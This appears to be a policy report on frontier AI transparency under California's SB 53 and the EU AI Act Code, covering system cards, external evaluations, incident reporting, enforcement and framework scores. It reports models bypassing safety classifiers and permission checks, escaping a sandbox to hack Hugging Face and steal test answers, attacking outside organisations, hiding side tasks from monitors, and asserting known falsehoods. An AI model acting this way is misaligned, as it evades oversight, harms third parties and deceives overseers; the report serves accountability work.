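METR (2026) answers those questions in a fuller account, which it wrote for the same card and also published itself. METR had access to the model through Anthropic's API for ten business days and used five tasks. It wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR said it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess the model's alignment. It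 worked without payment and drafted the text, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version.

These details show that METR's findings support Anthropic's general conclusion about AI research but do not confirm that the model is below the company's threshold. The findings provide no evidence about weapons or misalignment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also names Frontier Design as an outside evaluator.

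SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) provides even more useful evidence, because the testers found a fault. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October, 22 days before release. OpenAI supplied several versions of the model, including one with its biological filters switched off and one with no biological safeguards. An early version without the filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

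SecureBio's account shows that OpenAI had two layers of protection, that the inner one was failing until a few weeks before launch, and that the outer one held. Readers can use this to ask sensible questions about what would happen if someone got past the filters. But SecureBio published the account on 2 December, 15 days after OpenAI released the model. SB 53 does not require anyone to publish outsiders' own reports and sets no deadline for them.

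#### Results that leave the question open

Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 includes a result on manipulation, but the result settles little. The company tested how well a version of the model trained only to be helpful could run a simulated influence campaign. That version scored within the FCF's Tier 2 range for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models from very strong ones and used simulated people as targets.

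Both reasons are fair, but they leave readers without an answer. A high score on an easy test cannot rule out the capability, though a low score would have helped to do so. OpenAI faced similar uncertainty about the hacking skills of GPT-5.3-Codex and applied the higher rating as a precaution. Anthropic does not say in its executive summary whether it treated Mythos 5.1 as a Tier 2 model. Three weeks later, it reported that Opus 5.5 was slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 on the same kind of test and more capable than Opus 5, again without giving a tier in the summary.

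Rates can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission controls and, very rarely, launching other agents with permission checks disabled. The company says these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but that could still mean almost 1,000 cases in 10 million completions. Anthropic's explanation that the model was trying to finish users' tasks and had no independent goal is more useful to a reader than the percentage.

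OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This figure is relative, so readers also need the number of flags for Sol to judge whether Astra's rate is high.

Some tests are too new or too small to be strong evidence. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have learned the answers from published papers. But with only 21 results, a few lucky guesses could noticeably change the score, and OpenAI calls the test exploratory. In Sequitur Research's test, which is closer to a real threat, the model had to modify the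 DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design checks on its own work.

The companies do publish unfavourable results. Anthropic reports that, of the models it evaluated, Opus 5.5 refused the smallest share of malicious requests when tested as an agent without its production safeguards. It also helped with the largest share of legitimate security work, so the two results may have the same cause. Paired figures like these are more useful to readers than a general assurance that the model is safe.

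### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5

Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Opus 5.5, released in September, show how its reporting changed during SB 53's first year. The law was already in force in February, so the comparison includes no report from before it took effect.

The most useful change is that Anthropic had already published its August Risk Report when it released Opus 5.5, and the model's card refers readers to that report. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) was out by 6 February. The separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model followed on 10 February, when the company added links to it in the updated version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). For at least four days, people could read the test results but not the full argument for why the risk was acceptable.

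SB 53 requires only a summary at release, so the February delay was not necessarily a breach. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic published the part of the Risk Report on misalignment about a month before it released Opus 5.5, and that part deals mainly with Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2". The drawback is that readers have to accept that an argument written before the release still applies.

Anthropic also became less confident in its conclusions about misalignment. In February, it described the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In the September cards, it described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, no longer very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The two assessments do not cover exactly the same risk, but the public can see the direction of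 the change because Anthropic stated its conclusion in words each time.

The summaries also improved. The earlier card opens with an abstract describing the kinds of tests it contains. The later one opens with an executive summary that gives findings for each area and refers to both the FCF and the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

SB 53 may have encouraged these changes. But between the two releases, Anthropic also introduced regular Risk Reports in version 3.0 of its RSP, which explain the better timing more directly than the law does.

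Within a few months, OpenAI made a comparable change, moving the assessment of dangerous capabilities, the part that matters most for SB 53, closer to the front of its system card. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, the assessment begins on page 71, after sections on health, false statements and alignment. In the GPT-6.2 card, it is the second section, and the biology tests start on page 7.

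Transparency reports can change after release. Anthropic corrected the February card at least three times that month. Most of the corrections were trivial, such as lowering one test score from 70.7% to 70.6%, but one narrowed a commitment about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 by changing the phrase to "all future frontier models". Anthropic said the new wording matched its original promise. Readers could spot the change only because Anthropic published a changelog, which SB 53 does not require for a transparency report. The GPT-6.2 card also has a changelog.

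### What an EU Model Report adds

The public reports were not necessarily written as Model Reports, so gaps between them and the Code's requirements are not breaches. But the comparison shows how much of a Model Report the public can reconstruct. The required contents in the left column come from the Code's safety chapter, as published by the European Commission.

| Model Report contents | Closest public material | What it lacks |
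|---|---|---|
| How the company developed the model | Fable 5.1 card, p. 11: training data and methods in outline | A description of the model's architecture |
| How the company intends the model to behave | Claude's constitution and the Usage Policy, linked from the card | The system prompt |
| Why the risks are acceptable | Anthropic's August Risk Report; Gemini 4 Argon report, pp. 79–89 | Material that Anthropic redacted |
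| What would undermine that justification | Limitations in the Risk Report, p. 67; key assumptions in the Gemini report, p. 86 | Not necessarily the specific conditions the Code asks for |
| Test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs for each relevant test | Results throughout the cards | An appendix of random samples in the Fable 5.1 card |
| Security measures | Short section on weight security in the Risk Report, p. 82 | A dedicated section in the Fable 5.1 card |
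| Plans for the next six months | None in the Fable 5.1 card's list of contents | The whole item |
| Developments that change the wider risk | Fable 5.1 card, p. 136: the model's control over its written reasoning | Little, for this example |

The last row favours the public reports. The Code lists a model's reasoning becoming less legible as an example of a change that the AI Office should know about, since people monitor models partly by reading their reasoning. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

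#### The justification for accepting the risk

Unlike SB 53, the Code requires a company to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, how large a safety margin it left, and how it decided to go ahead. These explanations are harder to give with a list of test scores.

Anthropic's Risk Report is the most developed public answer. The company breaks its case on misalignment into eight main claims, so that a critic can attack a particular step. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is very unlikely. Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence:

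- experience with its earlier models;
- experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly;
- the particular training processes it used;
- its assessment of the models' alignment.

Anthropic describes two of the supporting conclusions as only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case only if they can fail independently. A model that could recognise tests and behave well in them might make both the current assessment and the earlier ones that make up Anthropic's experience misleading. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations and warns that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes.

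This is much more useful than a bare statement that the risk is low, but the public version is incomplete. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic redacted the title of one appendix, so readers cannot tell from the contents page what the appendix was about. The Code allows far fewer redactions, so if the reasoning that Anthropic withholds from the public is part of the case for a model sold in Europe, the AI Office should see it.

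#### The description of intended behaviour

The Code requires signatories to specify the principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt. A link to a published document is enough. SB 53 has no equivalent item, because its "intended uses" item covers what customers should do with the model, not how the model should act.

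The difference affects how readers interpret test results. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 complied more often than its recent models with system prompts that asked it to state something it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. This is a fault if Anthropic wants the model to be honest whatever a business customer asks, but some of these cases may be acceptable if it allows customers to set up harmless fictions. To tell which applies, readers have to compare the score with the constitution, the public document that describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have.

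A full specification of refused topics would also have to distinguish the uses Anthropic forbids, which its Usage Policy covers, from the other requests its filters block. The company expects the filters on Fable 5.1 to stop some harmless or borderline requests about cybersecurity, because it has chosen a wide safety margin.

When Anthropic tested the model on claude.ai, its own chat service, safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. A business that uses the model through the API with a different prompt might not get the same protection. A company must give the system prompt to the AI Office, but SB 53 does not require the company to publish it.

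#### What happens after release

The public may also stop getting new information about a model after its release. The European Commission's Code lists even a near miss involving a similar model as a possible reason to update a Model Report. SB 53 requires a new transparency report only if the model has substantially changed.

In July, for example, Anthropic based its case for Opus 5 partly on its finding that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. In August, it became less certain about misalignment in general and raised its risk assessment from very low to low. The Code would require Anthropic to consider whether that undermined the Model Report for Opus 5, but under SB 53 it could leave the July card unchanged, and anyone who read only that card would not learn about the change.

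## Confidential filings and what regulators have done

Developers give regulators more than they publish. In California, OES receives summaries of catastrophic risk from companies' internal use of their models, and reports of critical safety incidents. In Europe, the AI Office receives full frameworks, Model Reports and reports of serious incidents. The public knows what these filings must contain but very little about what companies have sent.

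| Filing | Form | How many | How good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of risk from internal use, to OES | Online portal; SB 53 does not set the contents | OES gives no figure on its page about the Act | Not publicly known |
| Critical safety incident reports, to OES | The same portal, which is also open to the public | OES gives no figure on its page about the Act | Not publicly known |
| Frameworks and Model Reports, to the AI Office | The Code lists the contents in detail | The Commission gives no figure in its account of the first year | Not publicly known |
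| Serious incident reports, to the AI Office | Commission template | At least one, from OpenAI | Not publicly known |

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company's staff usually have its strongest models first and may run them with fewer safeguards. Companies also use these models to help build the next ones. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, insert weaknesses into code or corrupt the next model's training data.

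The summaries, due every three months by default, must cover "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The word "any" means that a developer that makes no assessment in a quarter has nothing to summarise. Skipping an assessment promised in its framework would break the law, but the developer can choose to promise few assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, companies have a reason to skip the assessment or do it less thoroughly.

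OES has published little guidance on what developers should write. Its web page on the Act, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure filing portal and quotes the statute, but does not set a length or list questions that a summary should answer. A company might therefore comply by writing that it had assessed the risk from internal use and found it low.

#### What a useful summary would contain

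Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions to fill this gap. The questions cover any model that a developer uses for work that shapes its own research, development or infrastructure, even if the developer also sells it to the public. They fall into four categories, and the researchers suggest that companies start with one question from each.

| Category | Question to answer first | Other examples | Main concern about disclosure |
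|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in important areas? | Scores on tests related to automating AI research; share of internal computing they use | Competitors could learn the company's research strategy |
| Use | What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? | Types of task; how long models work without human direction | Trade secrets; criticism if models work with little oversight |
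| Safeguards | What protections are in place? | Attempts to fool the monitors; tests for misalignment | Attackers or misaligned models could learn how to evade them |
| Governance | Which behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond? | Prohibited uses; who has access | Embarrassment; competitors could cite weak practices to excuse their own |

The question about human review would be especially informative. If models proposed 10,000 changes to a company's training code in one quarter and experts reviewed 2,000 of them, OES would know that four in five changes were made without expert review, and could ask what automated checks the company used instead.

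To address the concerns in the last column, the researchers recommend a general public report and a more detailed confidential one for regulators or trusted evaluators. They suggest companies could base the public version on the summaries they already send to OES, with sensitive parts removed. Some companies have published similar facts. For example, Anthropic has disclosed that its staff became about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, and that it set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before using it widely inside the company.

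The researchers want a new report whenever a company's internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. Under a purely quarterly schedule, a company could start using a much stronger model the day after it filed, and OES might not hear about it for almost three months. But internal use changes often, so this proposal might lead companies to rush their reports.

#### What companies have said they file

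Companies reveal little about these summaries in their published frameworks. Meta promises to send them "as appropriate", and Google does not mention them. OpenAI assesses internal models only "in some cases", so it may have nothing to summarise in others. Anthropic's public Risk Reports are probably the best guide to what a good summary looks like.

OES would also find it hard to check what it receives. Charnock and colleagues accept that a company could understate its risks, but think it has little incentive to, because regulators could later use the written record against it. That argument is weaker for confidential documents than for public ones, because far fewer people can compare them with the facts. An honest company can also be wrong about its own safeguards. The researchers mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security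 systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Incident reports

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed a large difference between the two regimes. OpenAI was testing how well two models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a sandbox without internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

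OpenAI may not have had to report this to California. Arnold and Llerena note that three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The remaining kind concerns a model that deceives its developer, and the attack would have to meet three conditions:

- **The model used deception to subvert controls or monitoring.** The models got around their restrictions, but public accounts do not establish whether they tried to hide it.
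- **This happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.** The attack arguably meets this condition, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
- **It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

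Their doubt about the last condition is debatable. A model that can find an unknown flaw and break into a company without being told to has many of the skills needed for a billion-dollar attack. But they make a good case that the test is badly designed, since officials often need the details of an incident to judge whether it indicates greater risk. Even a mandatory report has to include little more than the date and a brief summary, so it might not explain how hard the sandbox was to escape or how long OpenAI took to notice.

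OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the AI Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

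OpenAI does not report every incident. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May, and alleged that the agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. The company also filed no report when its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

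Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read the term "serious incident" narrowly. The AI Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be, so neither omission is necessarily a breach. But if companies report only incidents that are already public or clearly serious, the AI Office will miss smaller ones that could be early signs of a larger failure. Earlier that month, the Commission had urged developers to take incident reporting seriously.

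### Frameworks and Model Reports at the AI Office

The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers are implementing the Code and that the AI Office received information from providers in its first year. It does not say how many frameworks or Model Reports the AI Office has received, which companies sent them, or whether any were incomplete.

If each of the seven frontier developers that signed the safety chapter has a model with systemic risk, the AI Office should have at least seven frameworks, plus a Model Report for most major models those companies have released in the EU since August 2025. This rough estimate is based on what the Code requires and is not evidence that the companies complied.

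The AI Office's first formal requests for information, sent in August 2026, hint at where it thought the documents fell short. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions to Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office wanted to know:

- how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model;
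- how much access they give external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

A complete Model Report should already cover security measures and external evaluation. The requests may mean that some reports lacked detail on these subjects, or that the AI Office was asking companies that had not signed the Code. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

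### The enforcement record

| Date | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to August 2026 | AI Office | Receives information and holds compliance dialogues, without power to fine |
| 24 August 2026 | AI Office | Sends its first formal requests for information |
| August 2026 | California Attorney General | Opens a formal investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack |
| Late September 2026 | California Attorney General | Serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
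| October 2026 | AI Office | Sends OpenAI and Anthropic requests about attacks by their models |
| 16 November 2026 | California Attorney General | Sues OpenAI under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance |
| November 2026 | European Commission | Is reported to have asked both companies for more information |
| 4 December 2026 | European Commission | Is reported to be preparing formal investigations of both companies |

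#### Europe

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, called the first year "very cooperative". The August requests were more formal but still fairly mild. A company that ignores one receives a second request, and the Commission can fine it for not replying only after that. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright, including some that had not answered informal ones.

The Commission became more forceful after the summer's incidents. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously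 mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the attacks. It had found that the documents they disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. This is the closest thing to a public assessment of the quality of what companies have given the AI Office, though it does not appear to concern their Model Reports.

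According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had also asked by late November how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. Other questions concerned reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

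The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research, because both companies' models attacked outsiders during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had already disputed the Act's reach in October. Both companies signed the Code, which calls for testing models during development, so the Commission has some basis for examining what they do before release. But if the exemption covers these tests, the AI Office will have little power over the stage at which companies run their strongest models with the fewest safeguards.

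The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what companies tell it. A report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Pour Demain and other groups later urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, Uuk reports. The office does have some outside help. The European Commission has set up a panel of 60 independent experts, appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

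#### California

The Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI is the state's most important known action against a frontier developer, but it does not rely on SB 53. It is therefore unlikely to settle what the Act requires.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions, because the Act has "no systematic way to verify compliance". The record so far fits that prediction. The Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on a system card OpenAI had published, and the Hugging Face attack became public because the victim disclosed it. No known case began with a confidential filing, though one could have without the public knowing.

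### The choices California still faces

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, is more optimistic about the Act's design. It describes a system in which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Without mandatory audits, the state will have to do much of that checking through the way it implements the Act. The report identifies three early choices:

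- **Which companies the Act covers.** OES needs to know this to notice when a company that should file has not.
- **How detailed frameworks must be.** If a company promises only "appropriate" assessments of internal use, OES has no clear standard against which to compare its summaries.
- **How to triage information about incidents.** Anyone can use the portal, so OES must separate urgent warnings, such as a model deceiving its monitors, from minor complaints.

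Carnegie also advises California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, now works at OES. Another writer has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

Arnold and Llerena go further and would give agencies the power to refine the reporting rules and investigate incidents. This would address the main weakness of the current system, because a short report is useful mainly if someone can follow it up.

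Federal policy could also change what OES receives. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that OES can accept a federal incident reporting standard in place of the state's own. Companies that followed the federal standard would then satisfy the state's incident reporting rules.

### What California must publish from January 2027

Besides the Department of Technology's recommendations on the Act's definitions, the state must produce two yearly reports, one from OES on critical safety incidents and one from the Attorney General on whistleblowers' reports. The OES report will contain only anonymised and combined information (McGuireWoods, 2025). It could show how many incidents OES has handled and perhaps what kinds they were, but it will not show which company was responsible or whether a particular company reported on time. Anonymity may be hard to preserve because the Act covers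 so few developers, which gives OES a reason to leave out details.

A low number will be hard to interpret. If OES reports no incidents for 2026, that could mean no model did anything dangerous, companies failed to report, or events like the Hugging Face attack did not meet the definition. The report also does not have to cover the summaries of risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the public may never learn whether they were adequate.

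## How outside assessors judged the documents

Outside assessors have given the developers' documents low marks for quality, but a low mark does not show that a company broke SB 53 or the AI Act. The assessors used their own standards, which in some respects go beyond the law. Some of the documents they judged were voluntary policies, not legal frameworks, and companies have since replaced many of the versions they judged.

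### SaferAI's scores for 12 frameworks

The most detailed public scoring comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that 12 companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The researchers used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 25% if it partly addresses it, 50% if it addresses it moderately well, and up to 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The team published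 its reasoning for all 780 scores.

The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally towards the total.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks, and what the company discloses | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and evidence that they work | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
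| Risk identification | Known risks, unknown risks, and how harm could happen | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and the thresholds that follow | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |

Stelling and colleagues consider risk analysis and evaluation the weakest area, since ten of the 12 companies scored below 22% on it. Governance has the most room for quick improvement because companies can copy practices from older industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still being developed.

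The last column combines the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. Suppose one company scored 75% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scored 25% and 50%. Neither would average more than 43%, but a company that matched the higher score on each would average about 63%. A company that matched the highest score on all 65 criteria would score 54%, three times the median. This suggests that companies could do much better by adopting practices that others already use, although 54% would still be far below the study's ideal.

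All 12 companies scored 10% or less for having a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed. They also all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they will tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

#### One criterion: an executive risk officer

One criterion is whether the company has a senior executive dedicated to managing risk, like a bank's chief risk officer. This person is meant to have the authority to resist commercial pressure to release a product.

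Anthropic scored 75% because it described a similar position in detail. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it fully. Most of the others scored nothing, so the median was 0%. Cohere came last overall but did better on this criterion than OpenAI, Google and Meta.

The combined score for this criterion is therefore 75%, which any company could reach by documenting a role like Anthropic's. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its internal governance but not to have this role, so a company could score 0% on this criterion and still comply.

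#### The versions SaferAI scored

A version of the study mentions events from February 2026 but still scores Anthropic's May 2025 policy. For the other companies, publication dates and the study's descriptions suggest that it scored the versions in the table. All seven versions date from before SB 53 took effect.

| Company | Score | Framework scored | Published since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Frontier Compliance Framework; versions 3.0 to 3.4 of the policy |
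| OpenAI | 33% | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework |
| Meta | 21% | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
| Google | 20% | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
| Microsoft | 18% | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | February 2026 version |
| Amazon | 18% | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Nothing known |
| xAI | 16% | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Versions of December 2025 and June 2026 |

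Anthropic's entry is the most misleading as a guide to compliance. Stelling and colleagues scored its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) because it was more comprehensive than its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), which already existed when they completed the study. The study's highest score therefore went to a voluntary policy, which Anthropic has since weakened.

#### What the scores leave out

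The study measures only whether a company has written down a commitment, not whether the commitment is well designed or whether the company keeps it. A company can earn points for a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, and one with good internal practices may score badly because it has not published them. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

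Anthropic had the highest score for risk treatment, which includes safeguards against misuse. In August 2026 it disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. The gap affected protection against known chemical and biological weapons. Assessors could not have found it by scoring the company's framework.

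### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared five companies' frameworks with the Code's measures in November 2025. This method is closer to a legal test than SaferAI's. However, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all published new frameworks since then.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Only one domain, with four indicators, concerns safety frameworks. Another covers the risk assessments that companies carried out on their flagship models.

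Seven experts in AI research and governance reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Each expert gave every company a letter grade in each domain, based on an absolute standard, and chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades.

| Company | Overall | Change since winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | None | B- | C+ |
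| OpenAI | C | Down from C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | None | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | Up from D | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | Down from D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | None | D- | F |
| xAI | F | Down from D | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | Down from D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded before | F | F |

The panel graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI higher on their written safety frameworks than on their safety practices overall. The framework grade is more informative about compliance because the overall grade also covers subjects with little connection to either set of reporting rules, including military use, watermarking, user privacy and whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence.

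The panel complained that the frameworks had "weak teeth", but the weaknesses differed by company. The Future of Life Institute wanted Anthropic to replace thresholds described in words with numerical ones. It wanted OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before using a model widely, and to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It urged Meta to introduce audits of its framework.

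The institute was harsher about xAI, where it found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. For example, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model exceeded xAI's own limit. The D applies to xAI's earlier approach, because the evidence stopped before its current framework took effect on 30 June. The evidence also covered only six days after OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework.

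The grades are harder to check than SaferAI's scores because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Readers can see the evidence and the average, but not whether the reviewers broadly agreed. Some reviewers also campaign on AI policy. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded Encode, whose general counsel publicly supported the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's framework. The grades may still be right, but this is a reason to give the specific criticisms more weight than the letter grades.

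### METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Unlike the other two assessors, METR has had access to unpublished material, which it has used to review Anthropic's Risk Reports. The table covers its three reviews from 2026.

| Published | Section reviewed | Unpublished material | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Automated research, February report | Additional documents from Anthropic | The risk was very low, but the report did not establish this |
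| 20 October | Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| 5 November | Automated research, August report | A private version of the report and extensive other data | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

#### The October review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

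The outside assessors agreed with Anthropic mainly because its models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training. Their reasoning is close to the first main claim in Anthropic's own argument, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This reasoning becomes weaker with each more capable release.

Jurkovic and colleagues at METR also read examples in the internal version of the report that Anthropic had removed from the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the main safeguards on internal use, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

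The three reviewers relied only on the internal report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither. The reviewers say Anthropic's comments did not change any of their conclusions.

#### How fast AI was speeding up research

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the models Anthropic had on 15 July might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

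*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private reports, which differed on how much AI had accelerated the company's research. The public report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

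The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it would be hard to call false, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. A reader could reasonably have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5. The difference matters because version 3.0 of the RSP set the threshold for automated research at a doubling of the earlier pace of progress.

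The research tier in the FCF, Anthropic's legal framework, has matched the RSP's since late July. If METR's early warning threshold is that tier, METR's doubts also apply to the FCF's version, although METR did not review the FCF.

#### A sound conclusion with poor evidence

Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used its models. In its May review, METR (2026) thought the survey was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

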